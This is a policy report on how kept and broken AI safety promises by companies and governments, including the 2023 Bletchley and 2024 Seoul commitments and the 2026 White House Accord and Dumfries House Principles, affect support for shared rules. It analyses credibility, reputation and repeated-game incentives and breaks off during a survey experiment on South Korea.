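# How Broken and Kept AI Safety Promises Affect Support for Shared Rules

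## Promises, regimes and the ways a promise ends

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the governments of the countries where they work, have made many public promises about safety. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to publish their plans for handling those abilities and, in extreme cases, to hold a model back. Governments have promised to cooperate on the risks. Very few of these promises carry a legal penalty for breaking them. Companies and governments have kept some, weakened others and dropped a few. A developer that follows safety rules may release its models later than its rivals, and a state that imposes them may lose business to one that does not, so each has good reason to check whether the others have kept their promises before accepting such rules.

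Governments may face that decision soon. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. Hesitant governments will read opinions like those in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies. Its expert panelists concluded that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' conduct, which made their stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute has campaigned for slower AI development, and the panel gave an opinion rather than a count of broken promises.

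In this report, a commitment is a public statement that an actor will or will not do something, made so that others can rely on it. "Promise" and "pledge" mean the same thing. If a chief executive announces that the company will publish a test report with every new model, that is a commitment, because customers, rivals and regulators can plan around it. Telling an interviewer that safety is important is not a commitment, because it doesn't specify anything the company will do.

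A regime is a set of shared rules on one subject that several actors say they will follow, with or without a treaty. Its coalition is the group of actors that currently support it and follow its rules, which is often smaller than the list of signatories.

Credibility is the probability, in the eyes of others, that an actor will keep a given commitment. Reputation is what others believe about an actor's future conduct because of its past conduct. A company with a poor reputation can still make a highly credible promise if a court will enforce it or if keeping it requires almost no sacrifice. People may also disbelieve a company with an excellent reputation if its promise would require too much sacrifice. Durability is how long a commitment keeps its original content once keeping it starts to require sacrifice. If a promise has never required any sacrifice from its maker, nobody knows how durable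 it is, no matter how long it has stood.

### The main AI instruments

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Seven US companies; nine more companies joined by July 2024 | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies; four more joined later | None |
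| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Model providers that choose to sign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part; accounts differ on whether the companies signed | None |

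Only the EU code connects to duties that a regulator can enforce. The others look equally weak on paper, but they differ a lot in how easily an outsider could catch a party breaking them. At Bletchley Park, 28 nations (Fox News, *Britain's King Charles III demands 'urgency' and 'unity' to address AI risk*, 2023) resolved "to work together in an inclusive manner" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). It is hard to think of conduct, short of open hostility, that would plainly break that promise.

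The Seoul companies exposed themselves much more. FE News listed sixteen, from the US, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, that agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. Anyone can check whether a company published its framework on time, but it is far harder to judge whether it should have held back a particular model, because each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others "as appropriate".

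In the White House Accord, the leaders of six companies promised to set up four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine: internal monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks this monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of it. There is no penalty for breaking these promises. The accord is not legally enforceable, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding".

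Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not create a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single testing method. A company that hired a lenient evaluator would therefore probably still have kept its promise. The Accord also does not cover every important company. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

On 3 December the administration and the companies added dates to the Accord. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed themselves to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges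 from major frontier model developers*, calls these binding deadlines. That seems too strong, given the words "will aim to" and LaCasse's own report that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. But the dates do make the Accord easier to check, since by January an outsider can ask each company to name its auditor.

The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting between King Charles III and AI leaders in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks with participants. Its ten principles include prudence at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that the principles carry no penalties and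 that no body checks compliance. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) carries most of Ditchley's announcement, which disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system. According to a passage below the headline list, which Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) relays from the Guardian, absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement, which is left to later negotiation.

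The companies may not have promised anything at Dumfries House or afterwards. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports only that people from the companies worked on the text. If Constantin's narrower account is right, the principles are a statement of values that some employees helped to draft, and no company has made a commitment it could later break.

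### Five ways a commitment ends

A commitment can end through a secret breach, an open breach, a revision, an expiry or a lawful exit. People would ordinarily call most of these breaking a promise. "Defection" is a similarly broad term for any failure to cooperate when others expected cooperation, whether through breach, revision or exit. The term is adequate for counting lost cooperation but too imprecise for predicting what an actor will do next.

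A breach means breaking a commitment while it is still in force. The Soviet Union did so secretly when it ran a large biological weapons programme for well over a decade after joining the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Discovering a secret breach is especially bad news for an observer, for two reasons. The cheat wanted others to keep restraining themselves while it did not, so its assurances on other subjects become less credible too. The breach also went undetected while verification, meaning any way for others to check that a party is keeping a commitment, was supposed to catch it. Everyone else's clean record is therefore weaker evidence of compliance, because it rests on the same checks.

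An open breach involves no such deceit. Six of the sixteen Seoul companies are a likely example. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the model-testing non-profit METR, lists twelve companies with published policies, and IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are not among them. The survey was updated in December 2025, many months after the deadline, though a company might point to some other document as its framework. An observer has to work out whether a firm missed the date through neglect, because it no longer builds models near the frontier, or because it never took the pledge seriously, since each cause implies something different about its next promise. If the other members let an open breach pass without complaint, a prospective member also learns that they may not care much about the rule.

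Revision means openly changing the content of a commitment, usually to weaken it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety framework and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Some revision is healthy because methods for testing models change quickly. At Seoul, an OpenAI vice-president quoted by FE News praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Timing helps show which kind of revision has occurred. A developer that loosens a rule long before any of its models comes near the limit may simply have learnt something, but if it does so just as a model is about to cross the limit, the rule was not very durable. Outsiders struggle to judge this when a company publishes a new version without listing the changes and the reasons for them.

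Revision can also make a joint pledge ineffective without anyone formally breaking it. The Seoul companies promised to respect thresholds that they write themselves, so a company can raise its threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have ruled out, and still claim to have kept the joint promise.

A commitment expires when it reaches the end of its agreed term. The five-year interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missile launchers expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would continue to observe its limits. Expiry need not end the restraint, and it is not evidence of dishonesty on its own. Who refuses to renew, and why, is more useful evidence.

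Lawful exit means leaving a regime by a route that its rules allow. Canada did this in December 2011, when it gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. Strictly speaking, an actor that leaves this way has kept its word, since it only promised to follow the rules or give notice. Observers should mostly treat an exit as evidence of the actor's interests, not its honesty. But an actor can also leave to avoid a breach that is about to happen, and Canada's emissions were far above its target when it gave notice. An escape clause offers similar relief by letting a party suspend or lower its obligations in stated circumstances, but the party stays in the regime.

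Refusing to join a new agreement is different from breaking a promise. When the US declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025, it broke no promise to sign, but its refusal left a smaller coalition behind the statement.

### Whether the others comply, and whether it matters

A few broken promises make joining a regime foolish only if the regime needs full compliance to be worthwhile. A prospective member therefore has to ask both whether the others will keep their word and whether joining is still worthwhile if some don't. People often treat these as one question and conclude from a few broken promises that joining would be foolish.

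A company's risk in signing depends heavily on how many others must comply for the rule to be worth following. As an invented example, suppose that one of the Accord's six companies gives each of the other five a 90% chance of keeping a promise, and that the five decide independently. The chance that all five comply is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If the rule is worth following only when everyone follows it, the company has about a 41% chance of regretting its signature, even though each partner is fairly trustworthy. If three compliant partners are enough, the chance of getting at least three is above 99%.

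| Chance that each of the five keeps its promise | All five comply | At least three comply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% |

The lower row shows how the estimate might change after a run of broken promises. The change makes the regime that needs everyone unworkable but only slightly weakens the one that can tolerate two failures. The assumption of independence is the weak part of the calculation, since competitors watch one another and one departure can prompt the next.

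Much of the Accord probably belongs at the tolerant end. A developer that stops its models from breaking into other people's systems avoids lawsuits and embarrassment whatever its rivals do. The signatories more or less conceded this by committing to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is much less tolerant. If one company keeps it and a rival releases a comparable model, the first company loses sales and the public still faces most of the danger. The rival is then free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost.

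A company that fears being the only one to hold back can make a conditional commitment, a promise that binds it only if certain rivals hold back too. One rival's breach can then release the company from its own promise, so the promise has to state which rivals count and what evidence of a breach is enough.

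## What makes a safety promise credible

A company can make a safety promise sincerely and still break it, because it makes the promise in one situation and has to keep it in another. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when someone made it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would rather nobody lived there, so it announces that it won't build dams or levees. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the sensible policy. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement, and the government ends up paying for the dams. Patents pose the same problem. A government offers them to encourage inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it.

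Even far-sighted people acting in good faith can break this kind of promise. The government in the example considers the whole future each time it decides. But on Kydland and Prescott's account, no mechanism makes a later government care how expectations about its choices affected people earlier. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

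A developer might promise to hold back any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It gains goodwill from customers and regulators straight away, before it has such a model. By the time it has one, it has already enjoyed much of that goodwill and paid for the training, and a rival may be a few weeks behind. The same executives, with the same values, may now prefer to release the model. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, accept that a state's incentives can shift this way between negotiating a treaty and carrying it out. They add that the promise itself changes the later calculation, because other parties now expect the state to keep it. How much it changes the calculation depends on what the state or company would lose by disappointing them.

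### Giving up options and paying costs

The most direct way to make a promise credible is to make breaking it impossible. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling discusses how a bargainer can gain by giving up choices. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes that it will fight. A law against building on a flood plain works similarly, because if no houses are built there, the government never has to decide whether to protect them.

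AI developers have few ways to give up the option of breaking a safety promise. A company that promises restraint normally keeps the chips, staff and trained model it would need to break its word. It could delete the model, but it could probably train another. It is more realistic to hand the decision to someone else, for example through a contract that lets an outside evaluator veto releases. Even then, the company is bound only to the extent that it can't replace the evaluator or renegotiate the contract.

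If the option remains, the company can attach a cost to it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can do this. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance, for instance on mobilising troops, that can't be recovered whatever happens next. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they fail to follow through, typically by making a public statement so that voters will punish them for backing down.

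A developer that promises to test its models may later find it profitable to skip the tests, a problem called time inconsistency. A deposit that the developer would lose by skipping them can deter this in a way that money already spent on safety doesn't. Suppose one developer spends $50 million on a testing laboratory, and a second deposits $50 million with a third party, which keeps the money if the developer releases an untested model. Both could then earn an extra $30 million by skipping the tests. The first developer can't recover its $50 million either way, so the spending gives it no reason to run them. The second would lose $20 million overall by skipping the tests, so it runs them. If skipping them earned $200 million instead, the second developer would also profit from doing so, even after losing its deposit.

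Sunk costs can still be informative, because a company that never intended to test its models would have little reason to build a good laboratory. But they mostly show what the company intended when it spent the money. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars of international relations often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon separated the two. People make the same mistake when they treat a large safety budget as a guarantee of future restraint.

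Real actions often involve both kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising troops costs money regardless of the outcome and also raises the chance of winning a war, which changes the leader's later choice. Bluffing can be worthwhile in his model, but not in models with only one kind of cost. A testing laboratory may also have both effects, because it costs money to build and then makes the developer's promise cheaper to keep.

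Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later lower. In his experiments, all four kinds of cost could improve credibility when they were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. The salaries of a safety team resemble instalment costs. If the company stops paying them, outsiders may learn that its priorities have changed before any dangerous model exists.

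A public promise constrains the one who makes it only if somebody punishes the breach. In Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost that grows as the public confrontation continues. However, historical case studies have rarely found voters punishing a leader for the inconsistency itself. A developer also faces the problem that part of its audience may welcome the breach. Some employees may resign over a reckless release, but investors may be pleased with the revenue.

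### The value of future cooperation

When no court or audience will punish a developer for breaking a promise, rivals can punish it by withdrawing their own restraint. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers choose each round whether to hold back or race, and each receives one of four payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | R | S |
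| Company races | T | P |

Each company's payoffs rank T > R > P > S. T (temptation) is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, R (reward) for mutual restraint, P (punishment) for both racing, and S for holding back while the rival races. In a single round, racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both companies race and receive P, although both would prefer R.

Repetition can change this if the companies care enough about later rounds. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round counts as 9 today. A low d can reflect impatience or a belief that the relationship may soon end.

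Suppose that both companies follow a rule called the grim trigger: hold back until the other races once, then race forever. A company that always keeps its promise receives

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A company that breaks it now receives T once and P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition

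d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the prize for racing alone rises to T = 9 and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. The table shows a company whose d is 0.6 in both cases.

| Prize for racing alone (T) | Required d | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

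The company keeps its promise in the upper row and breaks it in the lower row, although its patience, honesty and leadership are the same in both. This is a problem for anyone who judges AI companies by their record. A developer that kept its promises while its models earned little has shown that it can resist a small T, but T may since have grown several times larger.

A lead that might be decisive makes things worse. Let p be the chance that a company which races alone gains a lead that no rival can ever undo, and suppose that it then collects T in every later round. If it fails to gain that lead, both companies race as before. The same algebra gives

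d(1 − p) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The possibility of a permanent win effectively lowers d. A very patient company with d = 0.95 will break the promise at T = 5 if it thinks p is above about 47%. At T = 9, the threshold drops to about 21%. As p approaches 1, the left side falls towards zero, and no amount of patience is enough to make the company keep its promise. The decision depends on the company's own estimate of p, not on the true probability, so a chief executive who tells investors that the first company to reach some capability will win everything also gives rivals, perhaps unintentionally, a reason to doubt the company's promises.

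Slow detection has a similar effect. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the company receives T twice before the punishment starts, so d², rather than d, must meet the original threshold. This raises the required d from 0.5 to about 0.71 when T = 5, and from 0.75 to about 0.87 when T = 9. Verification helps even if it leads to no fine, because it shortens how long a company can gain from cheating.

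Meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two companies that each expect the other to race will both race at any value of d. The grim trigger also depends on rivals carrying out the punishment, which is doubtful in AI. If one developer releases a dangerous model and the others drop their own precautions in response, they add to the public danger and may harm themselves. They might well prefer to forgive the breach, and a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking its promise.

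Harsher punishment also has limits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled two states that would each set a 100% tariff without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment could sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent punishment could sustain a cut of no more than 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts became deeper. The exact ceiling depends on the assumed payoffs, but the result suggests that rivals can't enforce every promise by threatening harsher punishment.

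### Promises that wait for rivals

The payoff S can stop cooperation from starting, even though it does not appear in the grim-trigger condition. A company that holds back alone receives S, the worst payoff, so it may refuse to promise anything even though it would be happy with mutual restraint. A conditional commitment reduces this risk because, if a rival breaches, the company receives S only until it notices and P after that.

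If two companies each promise to hold back once they have seen the other do so, both will keep racing while they wait, even if both are sincere. A joint starting point solves this, such as a promise that takes effect for everyone on the day the last of five named companies signs. Many treaties similarly enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them. But any one company can then block the agreement by refusing to sign.

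Each company judges for itself whether its rivals have complied, and a company that stands to gain from racing has an incentive to decide that they haven't. Chayes and Chayes describe a case from the Reagan years that shows how easily honest people can apply a double standard. The 1972 treaty on defences against ballistic missiles barred the United States from testing components of a space-based system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the tests were lawful. But the rules were secret, and the tests often passed because of design limits that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

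Innocent mistakes also damage cooperation. If two companies both hold back, but there is a 10% chance each round that one wrongly concludes the other has raced, a grim trigger will end their cooperation after ten rounds on average. A milder response, such as a temporary suspension under an escape clause, would make each mistake less damaging but would also be a weaker deterrent. Competitor clauses in developers' safety frameworks carry the same risk of false alarms, because a developer may know little about what its rivals have built or how they have protected it.

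### Easy promises and hard ones

How often states and companies keep their promises can be a misleading guide to how much to trust them, because they choose which promises to make. Downs and colleagues give the example of a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that the under-rehearsed orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply with nearly all their treaties because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

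Downs and colleagues call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, which in practice means how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Their examples include the 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement on missiles, which froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States had none under construction and let the Soviet Union finish those it was already building. They also argue that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention obeyed their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. AI developers that write their own risk thresholds could likewise comply fully and still fail to prevent harm if they set the thresholds too high.

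Chayes and Chayes are much less worried about deliberate cheating. They acknowledge that they are assuming states generally try to comply, since nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They attribute most non-compliance to vague wording, lack of capacity and the time that social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covered, as it required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so, which sanctions would not have provided.

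Chayes and Chayes also think some non-compliance with a treaty is tolerable, much as American police tolerate drivers who exceed the limit by about ten miles an hour on interstate highways. That seems right for late reports, but not for the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Chayes and Chayes concede that governments may settle for looser terms when they doubt that others will comply, which is close to the point of the orchestra story, but they think a loose agreement can lead to a stricter one. The first ozone convention, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research, but within five years its members had agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Downs and colleagues reply that deeper cooperation usually needs stronger enforcement, and cite trade as evidence. Under the old trade regime, a country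 that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments made deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

Neither side has a decisive set of cases. Downs and colleagues present the violations they cite as prominent counterexamples, not a representative sample. They also admit that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They argue that the Soviet political system had changed and the new governments would have made some of these cuts anyway, so the treaties required less than they appeared to. This is plausible, but it shows how much the argument depends on guesses about what governments would have done without a treaty.

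Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **What the party would have done anyway.** Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before they promised at Seoul to do so. Their compliance with that part of the pledge is therefore very weak evidence that the pledge changed their behaviour.
- **What happens as the promise gets harder to keep.** If compliance stays high while rules deepen and enforcement stays weak, Chayes and Chayes gain support. If it falls, or if parties refuse to accept deeper rules, the shallow-promise explanation looks better.
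- **How the violations happened.** A missing report from a government without trained staff suggests incapacity. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, which Downs and colleagues describe as 20% larger than the size Japan announced under the Washington Naval Treaty, suggests intent.
- **Which remedy works.** Clearer wording and technical help should fix ambiguity and incapacity, but they should do little about a party that profits from cheating.

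Oil tanker regulation shows why the last test is difficult to run. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report discharges from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check for a tank far more easily than catch a discharge, so better transparency may explain the improvement. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The regime changed transparency and penalties together, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed.

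It would be easier to tell why AI companies break safety promises if they received help before anyone imposed penalties. Suppose governments give every Seoul signatory a clear template for its safety framework and pay for expert testing. If the missing frameworks then appear, incapacity or confusion was probably the cause. If companies publish them promptly but loosen the thresholds whenever a profitable model is about to cross one, the help has produced the frameworks without reducing the temptation to release.

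## How a broken promise affects the next agreement

A broken promise can make an actor's next agreement harder to reach, depending on how potential partners respond. They first have to learn of the breach and decide whether it reflects the actor's character or its circumstances. They then decide which of the actor's other promises to doubt, and whether to refuse the next deal or demand better terms. The effect of a breach can weaken at any of these steps, so scholars who agree that states have reputations still disagree about how much those reputations matter.

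### How far one breach should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the reason for a breach matters so much. As an invented example, suppose that a government puts the chance that a developer is reliable at 0.8. Under ordinary commercial pressure, a reliable developer breaks a promise 5% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. The developer then breaks a promise. Beforehand, the chance of meeting a reliable developer that breaks its promise was 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the chance of meeting an unreliable one that does so was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The government should now put the chance that this developer is reliable at

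0.04/(0.04 + 0.10) ≈ 0.29.

Now suppose that the pressure was so severe that even reliable developers would break the promise 40% of the time, and unreliable ones 60%. The same breach leaves the belief at

(0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73.

Unreliable developers were ten times as likely as reliable ones to break the promise under ordinary pressure, but only one and a half times as likely under severe pressure, so a breach under severe pressure is weak evidence that a developer is unreliable. A good excuse persuades observers that a reliable developer might well have done the same. If an apology doesn't persuade them of this, the probability they assign to the developer being reliable stays at 0.29.

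The government can then work out whether the next deal is worthwhile. At a belief of 0.8, the chance that the developer keeps its next promise under ordinary pressure is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. If the government gains 10 from a kept promise and loses 20 from a broken one, it expects to gain 0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 20 = 5.8.

| What has happened | Belief that the developer is reliable | Chance that it keeps its next promise | Government's expected gain |
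|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 0.80 | 86% | 5.8 |
| Breach under ordinary pressure | 0.29 | 63% | −1.1 |
| Breach under severe pressure | 0.73 | 83% | 4.8 |

After a breach under ordinary pressure, the government would refuse the deal unless the developer added something worth at least 1.1, such as a deposit or a right to inspect. It would still accept the original terms after a breach under severe pressure.

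But an excuse can also make other developers' promises less credible. If the government accepts that reliable developers break their promises 40% of the time under severe pressure, it should expect that a developer it trusts at 0.8 will keep a promise under such pressure only 56% of the time. So a developer that drops a promise to pause and blames competition protects its own reputation by making every developer's promise to pause less credible.

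The calculation also assumes that the government knows a breach occurred. Suppose it hears only accusations, which follow 90% of real breaches but also 5% of kept promises. An accusation under ordinary pressure then lowers its belief to 0.44, compared with 0.29 after a known breach. Better verification would make real breaches damage reputations more and protect honest actors from false accusations.

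How quickly a developer recovers from a breach depends on how hard its later promises are to keep. If the government's belief that the developer is reliable has fallen to 0.29, the developer needs to keep four promises under ordinary pressure to bring it back above 0.8. If the promises are so easy that reliable developers keep them 99% of the time and unreliable ones 97%, it needs to keep more than a hundred.

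### When a breach is news

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman bases a theory of treaty compliance on much the same reasoning. He argues that a good reputation is valuable because it makes a state's promises more credible, so the state can get more in return for them. In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), he supposes that others expect a state with a good reputation to keep its word as long as it would lose no more than some amount X by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to keep its word only up to a smaller loss, Y.

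Observers learn about a state's type only when the cost of complying falls between Y and X. If the cost is below Y, everyone expects compliance, so Iceland would gain no reputation by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. If the cost is above X, everyone expects a breach, so observers learn nothing from one. Guzman's example of such a breach is a state that violates an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials.

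Guzman argues against Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two law professors who doubt that treaties can solve hard problems among many states. They point out that a state cares about more than its reputation for compliance, and that it complies with some treaties more than others. Guzman replies that nobody thinks reputation outweighs everything else, but that it gives a state one more reason to comply, which will sometimes be enough to change its decision. That seems right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always say after a breach that the other incentives were too strong.

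The model also assumes that observers know what a state would gain by breaking its promise, but AI companies often don't know this about one another. If a developer releases a model without the tests it promised, its rivals may be unable to tell whether it skipped them for a small profit or to avoid bankruptcy. The developer also has good reason to exaggerate the pressure it was under. Guzman accepts that later work could relax the assumption, and he calls the existing understanding of reputation primitive.

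Observers may also judge excuses unfairly. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders are more forgiving of allies than of adversaries. In the Bayesian example, an ally's breach might leave the government's belief near 0.73, while an identical breach by an adversary lowers it to 0.29. An American official who blames competition for an American developer's broken promise but bad faith for a Chinese developer's would make this mistake, unless the official had separate evidence about the pressure on each company.

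### Which other promises come into doubt

George Downs, one of the critics of shallow treaties discussed earlier, doubted that a breach in one area should damage trust in every other. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) describe hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer but can't build a website. If he is a stranger, you might decide that he is untrustworthy and not let him look after your house while you are abroad. If he has done other jobs for you faithfully for years, you are more likely to conclude that he overrates his programming and still let him look after the house.

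On one view, a breach should make observers doubt another of the state's promises only if two conditions hold. The same kinds of shock must affect how hard it is to keep both promises, and the state must value the second agreement no more than the one it broke. For example, a mild recession may make a loan harder to repay without making a promise about pesticides harder to keep. A state that abandons an agreement it values little may also still keep one it values highly.

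At one time, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its bills to NATO, the Western military alliance. Officials at each organisation knew about both records but planned according to how the United States had paid their own organisation. Similarly, NATO's members fought together against Yugoslavia under Slobodan Milosevic while the Americans and Europeans were in a trade dispute over bananas.

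The second condition implies that when a powerful country breaks a promise to a minor partner, its other minor partners should worry, though its major partners may reasonably decide that it would treat them better. When Haitian security forces turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American policy maker lamented the damage to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone then rushed to reassure Germany, because no German official would have thought that the United States valued its commitments to the two countries equally.

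Downs and Jones distinguish a loss of reputation from a punishment in another area. When the United States periodically threatened to keep China out of the World Trade Organization over human rights, it chose that threat because it would hurt China, not because it expected China to cheat on trade. States that had lost trust would cut back cooperation where another breach would hurt them most, whereas states trying to punish would cut it back where the offender had most to lose. An observer who sees a boycott after a broken AI promise should check which of these patterns it fits before calling it a loss of trust.

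Guzman replies that separate reputations can make some promises more credible. If other countries judge American trade promises only by America's record on trade, a single trade violation hurts the credibility of those promises more than it would if they averaged it with America's record on dozens of other commitments. The United States would have a stronger incentive to comply on trade and a weaker one in areas where it expects few useful agreements. The two sides disagree more about how many promises reputation can support than about whether it encourages countries to comply.

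If the argument applies to AI, a developer's broken testing promise should cast the most doubt on promises that the same rush to release would make harder to keep, such as a promise to hold back a dangerous model. It should cast less doubt on a promise to keep customers' data private. Even a good record on the same subject can mislead if the earlier temptations to break promises were small, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. Downs and Jones cite an economic model by Joel Sobel in which a player can build up such a record on purpose and exploit it once the stakes are high.

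### An experiment on South Korea's reputation

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) directly tests how far the public carries doubts from one subject to another. The researcher surveyed 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in late 2016. They all read about an invented security treaty in which South Korea promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that an independent organisation had found South Korea was keeping the promise, while others read that the organisation had found violations against captured North Korean operatives.

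Both groups then read that the two countries were considering a new agreement to protect historical artefacts in wartime. The Americans rated how likely South Korea was to keep the agreement, and the South Koreans rated how likely Americans were to believe that South Korea would keep it. Both groups answered on a seven-point scale, and the researcher converted their answers to percentages.

The violation lowered the Americans' rating by 23.3 percentage points, about one and a half steps on the scale, and the South Koreans' estimate of American trust by 12.6 points. Differences in translation and between the samples could account for the gap, so it does not establish that Americans reacted more strongly than South Koreans expected.

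In a second comparison everyone read about the violation, but the subject of the new treaty varied.

| Change in the new treaty's subject | Change in Americans' trust | Change in the trust South Koreans expected from Americans |
|---|---|---|
| From prisoners of war to wartime artefacts | +4.7 points | +5.9 points |
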